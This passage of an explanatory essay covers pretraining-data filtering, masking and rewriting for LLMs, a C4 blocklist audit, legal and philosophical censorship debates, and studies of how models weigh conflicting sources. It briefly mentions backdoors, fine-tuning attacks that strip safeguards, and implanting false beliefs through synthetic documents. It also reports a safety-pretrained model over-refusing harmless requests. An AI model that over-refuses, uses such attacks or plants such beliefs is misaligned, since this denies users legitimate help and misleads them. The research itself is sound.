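With the masked loss, the model learns nothing from predicting the insult, whatever probability p it gives the insult. The penalty discourages the insult and rises with p, from about 0.01 when p is 0.01 to 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.9.

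The researchers continued training a nearly finished Olmo model with 1 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens, about 5 percent of which came from Reddit pages that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these pages made the model better at recognising toxic comments, but it also wrote significantly more toxic text. With either new loss, the model recognised toxicity even better and wrote significantly less toxic text than it did after ordinary training. Training only on the harmless sentences from the same pages did not improve recognition, so the toxic sentences must have contributed to the improvement.

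These differences persisted after instruction tuning. But the researchers measured recognition with a linear probe, which shows that the model contains the information, not that it will use it to respond well. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, perhaps because it pushed the model away from the forum's general style. With more toxic text, toxic output still rose somewhat under the masked loss, but much less than under ordinary training.

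In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model on facts about invented authors while masking or penalising each author's name. The model still learned some of the facts but rarely wrote the names. It answered 20.8 percent of questions fully correctly with the masked loss and 22.3 percent with the penalty, compared with 28.2 percent after ordinary training and 3.5 percent without training. It wrote an author's name in 4.1 percent of answers with the masked loss and 1.5 percent with the penalty, compared with 34.3 percent after ordinary training.

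Rathi and Radford used the same masked loss to keep a model from learning medicine, but they tried to mask whole medical passages, which left little nearby text from which to learn the subject. Wang and colleagues masked only the authors' names and trained the model on everything else about them in the documents. A developer who masks too little may therefore teach a model what the mask was meant to withhold.

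### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also change harmful text before training a model on it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They then used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, to rewrite harmful pages with an explanation of the danger or the history behind them. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.

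One original page was a bare caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by forum menus. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism. The new text teaches an attitude that the caption lacked, but the opening that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the city, year and number of victims, which were all in the original. Rewriting can lose facts even when it is meant to preserve them.

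The researchers turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone makes a dangerous request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They also turned these conversations into articles about ethics. They inserted a tag into harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the tag when harmful text was likely. When the finished model writes, a search program can discard continuations that make the tag probable.

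Attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 8.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for an ordinary model. The model did no worse on standard tests of ability, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Since the method combines filtering, rewriting, refusals and tags, the overall result doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Adding good examples is in one way more practical than filtering, because the developer doesn't have to find every bad document. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about their added stories of well-behaved AIs, which need no new training method and don't obviously require special filtering of the rest of the corpus.

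### When to introduce the rewritten text

Maini and colleagues used the rewritten text from the beginning of training, but a model might benefit from learning ordinary language and facts first. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same kinds of text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, and introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20 percent of training, or after 60 percent. Until then, each model was trained only on text that the classifiers had judged safe. Another model was trained only on safe text throughout.

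With ordinary decoding, the models given the new text after 20 or 60 percent of training were the safest immediately after pretraining. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This supports the view that a model that has learned little about harmful requests may comply with them. The result resembles that of Li and colleagues, but here the useful text consisted of explanations and refusals, not raw abuse.

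The best time to start depended on how the researchers used and tested the model. When they used the tags to discard dangerous continuations, starting at the beginning usually worked best, probably because the model had more practice connecting the tag with harmful text. But against attacks designed to defeat the model, starting after 20 or 60 percent was better, even with the tags. Sam and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which can accidentally weaken safety training. Among these fine-tuned models, those that started after 20 percent held up best with ordinary decoding.

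Introducing the text early did not make the models less capable. All four models averaged between 35.6 and 37.2 percent on seven standard tests. On a trivia test, the model trained on rewritten text from the start scored 12.7 percent, and the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0 percent. Perhaps the rewritten pages preserved or repeated useful facts that the safe text lacked.

The models that started earlier also read more of the rewritten text, so the experiment changed the amount as well as the timing. Amount alone can't explain the results, since models that read more didn't consistently do better. But the mixed results suggest that developers shouldn't treat 20 percent as a general rule.

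### Knowledge and behavior

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tried to prevent different things. A model needs precise facts to answer a specialised question about viruses, and those facts come from a small part of the corpus. If it never learned them, removing its safeguards won't enable it to answer. But it can insult someone or agree to a harmful request by combining ordinary words with ordinary helpfulness, so deleting the worst examples leaves most of what it needs.

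O'Brien and colleagues suggest this explanation. They tested models from Maini and colleagues' project and found that filtering out generally harmful text didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly judges that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors.

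That describes the evidence so far well, but it combines two distinctions, one between knowledge and behavior and one between broad and narrow targets. O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford both removed a broad field, partly because a broad filter doesn't need to be precise. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that a single fact could be just as easy to remove if a developer could find every document that states it. With narrow targets, it may be finding the documents that is difficult in practice, rather than preventing the model from learning.

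The choice also depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the steering and safety training in place, so it can benefit from toxic text without exposing users to the untreated model. The developer of an open-weight model can't count on those protections staying in place. Both have good reason to filter out text about dangerous biology, though the company can more easily restore the missing knowledge for people who need it.

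None of the models in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. A capable model might also infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

### What carries over to false claims

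Some false claims resemble dangerous knowledge, and others are more like toxic behavior. The story of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish flight instructor, is specific and appears in only a few documents. A model could hardly learn it if a developer deleted all of them before training. The idea that people should distrust everything scientists say is more like toxicity, because it appears in many forms and a model could piece it together from text that no filter would remove.

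Deleting the Hansen story from the training data would still not protect a chatbot that searches the web. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data readily used information supplied in the prompt, and a chatbot could do the same with a false article. It might also be more likely to treat the story as true than a model trained on both the rumour and the Danish military's denial.

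A model can also produce falsehoods because it lacks the facts. Rathi and Radford's models still answered medical questions when they lacked the facts, and their claim that bone cysts are bacteria need not have come from a medical page. If a filter for medical myths also removed much of the accurate medical text, the model could invent new errors in place of the familiar ones. A developer would need to delete the myths but keep enough accurate text about the same subject.

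There is some reason to keep falsehoods in a corpus that also contains the truth, because a model trained without them may be less likely to learn the internal distinction between true and false that Ravfogel and colleagues found. But nobody has repeated the 4chan experiment with misinformation, so it is unclear whether adding 10 percent false text would make errors easier to correct or just more common.

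Masking would be harder to apply to false claims than to insults. An article might claim that a vaccine causes infertility and then advise young women to avoid it. If a developer masks only the claim, the model still trains on the advice and could learn the claim from it. Wang and colleagues' model learned about authors in this way, though it was not trained to write their names. The developer would have to mask everything that follows from the false claim, unless the rest of the page corrects it. False sentences are also harder to find than abusive ones.

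Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment is the closest test of rewriting. Correcting the posts prevented most of the damage, but there are too few results to show whether correcting them worked less well than leaving them out. The researchers also already knew what the police had said, whereas a language model rewriting millions of pages would have to identify each falsehood itself.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried false claims as a safeguard. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive biology documents to make them wrong, then added the false versions to the final stage of training, hoping the model would learn the errors instead of the real science. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

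Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, implanted single false claims with thousands of documents that agreed with one another. O'Brien and colleagues had each document rewritten separately, so the errors in one had no reason to match those in another. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that errors that contradict one another are hard to learn. If so, O'Brien's model may have learned the vocabulary and the true background without learning many of the mistakes. A developer who wanted to replace dangerous knowledge with falsehoods would probably have to invent a consistent false biology. The model would then give wrong answers to students and doctors as well as to attackers.

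## Filtering for adult readers and filtering for learning systems

Developers borrowed some of their filters from tools that protect people from what they might see, such as those that block adult websites in schools or suppress rude suggestions in search engines. Whether such a filter is justified depends largely on what a reader can do with bad text, which philosophers and courts have long argued about. A model in training can't do most of what a reader can. It may therefore need filters that would insult adults, and filters that suit a school may remove text it could usefully learn from.

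### Plato, Milton and Mill

In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates plans the education of an ideal city's future guardians. He wants censors to approve the stories that mothers and nurses tell, and to reject most of the existing ones. He would reject the poet Hesiod's tale of the god Cronus taking revenge on his father, because it might make a young man think it acceptable to punish his own father.

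Socrates gives two reasons for protecting the young in particular. They can't tell an allegory from a literal account, and what they learn early tends to stay with them permanently. Both reasons can apply to true stories. He would keep the Cronus story from most young people even if it were true, much as a developer might keep accurate weapons research out of a training corpus. But he wants nobody, old or young, to hear that a god caused evil.

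John Milton took nearly the opposite view in *Areopagitica*. According to First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*, he addressed it to the English Parliament in 1644, a year after it passed a law for licensing the press. Milton had little respect for a "cloistered virtue" that had never faced temptation, and thought that people become better by confronting what is bad. He also argued that reading all kinds of books is the safest way to explore vice and error.

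He trusted truth to defeat falsehood in an open contest, but his claim was about people who can weigh arguments. Experiments by Churina and colleagues and by Krestnikov suggest that when a language model is trained, the result depends heavily on how many documents take each side and whether the false ones agree with one another.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that people lose something even when a censor suppresses a false opinion. Someone who never hears the case against a true belief may hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Mill explicitly limited his argument to adults. He assumed a reader who already has beliefs and can compare a new argument with them.

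### What American courts let adults and minors read

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions turned this distinction into law. Michigan had made it a crime to offer the general public any book that might corrupt the young, and a Detroit court fined a man named Butler $100 for selling one to an adult police officer. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the law left adults with only what was fit for children, and he compared this to burning down a house to roast a pig. Michigan already had a narrower law that protected minors by banning the sale of such material to them.

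In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island shopkeeper who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. Although the magazines were not obscene for adults, the Court held that a state could define obscenity differently for people under 17 because it had an interest in supporting parents and in children's welfare. Parents remained free to buy the magazines for their children.

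The evidence of harm was weak. New York's legislature had declared that such material damaged young people's moral development. The Court doubted that this was an accepted scientific fact, but it required only that the legislature's belief not be irrational. A developer who removes text on a plausible suspicion of harm applies a similarly low standard.

Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the result, gave a reason that bears more directly on learning systems. He argued that freedom of speech includes each person's freedom to choose what to read, and that this freedom presupposes an ability to choose. He thought that a child, like a member of a captive audience, lacks that ability in some areas.

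The law still distinguishes between adults and minors. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that requires certain sexual websites to check that visitors are at least 18 (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*). The Court applied a less strict test than it had used for a federal law in 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025). Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a state should not restrict adults' access unless it has to (quoted in Ballotpedia, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*).

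A website can sort its visitors by age, but a developer usually trains one model that both adults and children will use. Restrictions for children can apply later, to a particular product's output, so the training text doesn't have to be suitable for children.

### An adult reader and a model in training

The table compares an adult reader with a model in training and gives the basis for each comparison. Some differences follow directly from how training works, researchers have measured others, and the remaining ones are supported by argument.

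| | Adult reader | Model in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to read | Picks a text and can stop | Trains on whatever the developer supplies | How training works |
| Judging a claim | Compares it with existing beliefs | Has no beliefs at first, and later resists some implausible claims | Measured in fine-tuning, argued for pretraining |
| Remembering the source | Often remembers it, but can forget | Sometimes learns more from a reliable source | Measured in models, but not side by side with people |
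| Repetition | Repeated statements seem truer | Repeated claims stick better | Measured separately in people and models |
| Combining harmless pieces | Limited by what one person reads and remembers | May connect facts from millions of documents | Argued |
| People later affected | Mostly the reader and those the reader talks to | Everyone who uses the model | Follows from use, but the amount of harm is argued |
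| Whose rights a filter limits | The reader's and the seller's | Perhaps those of users, writers and the developer | Argued |

A model in training has less control over what it reads than a child does. It can't skip any of the text it is given, and the loss rewards it for predicting a false sentence as much as a true one. Milton's and Mill's arguments therefore don't apply to it directly, because both depend on a reader who can reject what a book claims.

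Plato's worry that the young cannot recognize allegory applies fairly well to language models, since GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can fly, presumably because they do in stories. But his other reason for protecting the young, that early impressions last longest, may be wrong for models. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the most recent text may determine which habits prevail. If they are right, developers should filter the text used late in training more strictly than the text used early.

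Repetition affects both adult readers and language models, but a person who rereads an article usually knows that it is the same article. When a developer adds extra copies of a page with a high quality score to the training data, the training loss does not discount them.

The argument about combining harmless pieces applies more to dangerous knowledge than to false claims. One paper might explain how to grow a virus and another how to keep it stable in air, and neither alone would help an attacker much. An expert could connect them, but only after finding and understanding both. If a model can connect them for anyone who asks, a developer has to consider the whole collection of papers, and a filter that scores pages one at a time does not do that.

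Small errors matter more in a model than in a person because a model gives far more answers. If a false belief appears in one of every 100,000 answers, a model that gives 50 million answers a day will repeat it 500 times a day, whereas a person with the same belief may mention it a few times a year. A model also repeats corrections at this scale, which is a reason not to remove accurate text by mistake.

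The question of rights is the least settled. Michigan's law kept a book from adults who wanted it, but anyone can still read a web page after a developer deletes it from a corpus. The First Amendment also restricts governments rather than private companies. *Butler* would become more relevant if a government told developers which opinions to remove, or if so many people relied on models for information that text missing from the corpus became hard to find.

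### A word list from a search engine

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is an example of training data cleaned with a filter made for people. C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, and Google researchers used it to train models such as T5. C4's makers discarded every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

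A crude blocklist is reasonable for autocomplete, because the user can still type and search for a harmless word that it blocks. C4's filter removed a whole page if the same word appeared anywhere on it.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the list and compared the two versions. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8 percent) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21 percent). Removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. This difference is expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page, because longer pages have more chances to contain one. If a 500-word page has a 2 percent chance of containing a listed word, a 5,000-word page with similar vocabulary has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

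To find out what the list had removed, the researchers sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups contained pages on science, medicine, law and politics.

The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was therefore text the list was meant to catch, but the harmless part included pages about same-sex marriage and relationships. A model needs pages like these to discuss gay people as anything other than a sexual topic.

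The difference between dialects was larger. A statistical model trained on tweets classified each page by the variety of English it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These figures describe how pages are written, and the researchers didn't try to identify the writers' race. The gap exists partly because the list includes slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, and the list is applied the same way no matter who is writing.

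Only 0.07 percent of the pages in the final corpus were in African American English. If the list had removed 42 percent of such pages, their share without the list would have been about 0.11 percent. The list made a severe shortage worse, but most of the shortage already existed in the crawl or came from C4's other rules, including a strict test that a page is in English.

Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such a corpus to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, though they did not test this. They also note that text can be hateful without containing any word on the list, for instance through innuendo. They advise developers against using word blocklists on web text.

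### Filtering by web address

Several later projects applied blocklists to a page's address instead of its text, which takes little computation because the program doesn't have to read the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on the words in the address, with more weight given to more severe words. A medical article that mentions sex can pass this filter if its address is harmless.

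Some of the web address lists used to filter corpora come from tools for protecting people. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) based its adult-content filter on UT1, a list with about 3.7 million adult entries. Schools usually use UT1 to control pupils' internet access. It includes several social networks because their users can post adult material. Blocking a social network makes sense for a school, which loses little by it, but excluding one from a corpus could remove a great deal of ordinary conversation.

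*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) combined UT1 with a rule that blocks a whole site when the proportion of its pages containing banned expressions exceeds 0.005. If this means 0.5 percent, a site with 1,000 pages would be blocked once six of them contained such an expression. The researchers chose to catch as much harmful text as possible and accepted that the blocklist would include many harmless sites.

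More recent projects tend to combine lists of web addresses with classifiers that analyze the text. The Olmo team sorted pages by topic, and O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for one kind of dangerous biology. A classifier can at least treat a medical page differently from pornography, though it may repeat the biases of whoever labelled its examples. It is also easier to check whether a filter suits its purpose when it targets one named danger.

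### Whether a finished model reads like an adult

A finished model resembles an adult reader more than a model in training does. It already has something like beliefs when it reads a document in its prompt, and reading doesn't change its weights. If it could also judge how much to trust a document, Milton's argument would apply to it fairly well, and an operator could let it read almost anything.

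Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with six models. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting figures, and then made its own estimate. The conversations were about customer retention, the return on advertising, or the prevalence of a disease. In some versions, one source, an analyst, described a sound method but reported statistics that method could not have produced.

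For example, the analyst might report that a survey of 2,400 customers put retention at 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03. The interval should be about 3.5 points wide, and this one is 0.06 points wide. The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one case, the analyst claimed 49 percent while the others averaged about 82 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously narrow, then gave an estimate of 52 to 55 percent, which is an influence score of 0.82 to 0.91.

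When nobody else in the conversation agreed with the analyst, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics when given a claim alone but don't use this ability when they combine sources.

The detailed results support this better in some scenarios than in others. The table shows how often each model named the specific flaw when it saw the claim alone. It also shows the analyst's share of the total influence from all sources when the analyst reported no statistics, valid statistics or impossible statistics. If the sources were weighted equally, the analyst's share would be 25 percent.

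| Model | Retention: named the flaw alone | Retention: none / valid / impossible | Disease: named the flaw alone | Disease: none / valid / impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 35 / 48 / 43 | 84% | 51 / 62 / 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44 / 66 / 44 | 97% | 76 / 84 / 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60 / 72 / 60 | 96% | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 33 / 44 / 40 | 93% | 55 / 63 / 65 |
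| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 35 / 65 / 51 | 75% | 74 / 90 / 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45 / 62 / 46 | 20% | 61 / 69 / 76 |

The disease scenario fits the conclusion well. Five of the six models could usually name the flaw when they saw the claim alone, yet impossible statistics gave the analyst more influence than valid ones in every model. In the retention scenario, where the flaw is easiest to see, Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no extra credit for impossible statistics. They still trusted the analyst's method, but so would a reader who treated bad statistics as no better than none. In the advertising scenario, no model named the flaw more than 23 percent of the time when it saw the claim alone, so the models accepted the claim there mostly because they didn't recognize the flaw.

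Warnings helped some models. When the researchers told models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, Opus's influence score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. Sonnet's fell by 0.15 and 0.17, so it became about equally suspicious of both. Pradhan and Goley describe the general result as blanket scepticism, which fits Sonnet better than Opus. Checking each source separately before combining them isn't an easy solution either, because all six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed in isolation.

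The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that an adult would do better. Adults are also impressed by writing that merely looks rigorous. In earlier research that Pradhan and Goley cite, people without expertise rated a study more highly when it contained a meaningless equation.

Models differ greatly in how much they use a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often in the past. They then swapped the two records and measured how much each model's choices changed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both identified it every time. GPT-6 Sol always switched its choice when the records were swapped, while GPT-5.4's choices changed by only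 6.3 percentage points.

Whether two reports came from independent observations instead had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4, shifting its choices by 70.2 points, compared with 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol. Track record and independence are both sensible things to consider, but if a model always follows the source with the better record, other factors can have little effect on its choice. Zhang and colleagues also found that an explicit principle for weighing sources increased the effect of the track record by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two Qwen models, so some of this judgement may depend on instruction.

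So a finished model can resemble a careful adult reader, a careless one or something in between. An operator who lets a chatbot search the web would have to test the particular model to find out which. But a mistake about a document does less harm here than in training, because it affects only the answers based on that document.

### Five texts under two filters

Suppose one filter is meant to spare adults offensive material they didn't ask for, and another is meant to keep a model from learning falsehoods, contempt or dangerous skills. The choices below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested them together.

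| Text | Filter against offence | Filter for training |
|---|---|---|
| An article debunking a vaccine myth | Keep | Keep, and make sure that a topic filter doesn't remove it along with the myth |
| A history that quotes racist speeches | Keep, perhaps with a warning, though a word list would remove it | Keep, perhaps without training the model to predict the quotations |
| Calm, polite propaganda | Keep | Remove or label it, especially when few other sources cover the subject |
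| A paper on making a virus more transmissible | Keep | Remove it from an open-weight model's corpus, or store it separately for trusted users |
| An erotic novel | Put it behind an age check | Keep or limit it, depending on what the model is for |

The worst mistakes a word list would make are removing the history book, which explains why the speeches were wrong, and keeping the propaganda, which contains no bad words and may come from a respectable-looking site. Propaganda is also the hardest of the five to handle well, because a developer has to decide which accounts of a dispute are false or misleading.

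The two filters differ most on the virology paper. An adult scientist may have good reason to read it, and it offends nobody, but a model could learn a dangerous skill from it. Many people would not want to come across the novel unexpectedly, but a model would learn few false claims and no dangerous skill from it. A developer making a tutor for children might still leave the novel out, while one making a tool for novelists would have reason to keep it.

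### Objections

One objection to filtering is that a model must be trained on harmful text to recognise it. Milton made a similar argument about human readers. Experiments that kept toxic text in the corpus give the objection some support, but exposure alone made those models more toxic, and researchers had to add the restraint that Milton expected readers to exercise themselves.

A second objection is that filters reflect their makers' politics. The audit of C4 partly supports this, since a list that looked neutral removed some groups' writing far more often than others'. It did not find a political motive, but users would get the same model with or without one. In his dissent in *Ginsberg*, Justice William O. Douglas warned that if a reasonable fear of harm is enough to justify a law, people could make a case for "protecting" many groups besides children. A developer who removes propaganda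 could likewise start removing unpopular opinions.

Leaving everything in also favors some views, because the web already overrepresents some writers and some governments publish far more than their critics can. A better safeguard is to let outsiders see what a filter removes. Dodge and colleagues could measure the word list's effects because they published versions of C4 with and without it. Developers who keep their corpora secret could at least publish how often a filter removes text from different groups, languages and political positions.

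The last objection is to the comparison with children. Adults restrict what children read partly for the children's own sake, and usually expect them to choose for themselves later. The court in *Ginsberg* relied on parents' authority and children's welfare, neither of which has an obvious equivalent when a company filters a corpus. A model may also answer virology questions better than most adults but be worse at detecting that two documents came from the same propagandist. Evidence about children's learning doesn't carry over easily either, since some of it, like the results from Kempe and colleagues' chains, may only reflect weaker memory.

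The comparison is more useful for thinking about how a text is presented. In a passage quoted in *Ginsberg*, the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin reported that some of his colleagues thought reading pornography was unlikely in itself to harm a child. They worried more about adults openly permitting it, because a child who knows that adults disapprove of a text is partly protected from it. This was clinical opinion, not an experimental result, but the security-course control in Betley and colleagues' experiment suggests that something similar happens in models.
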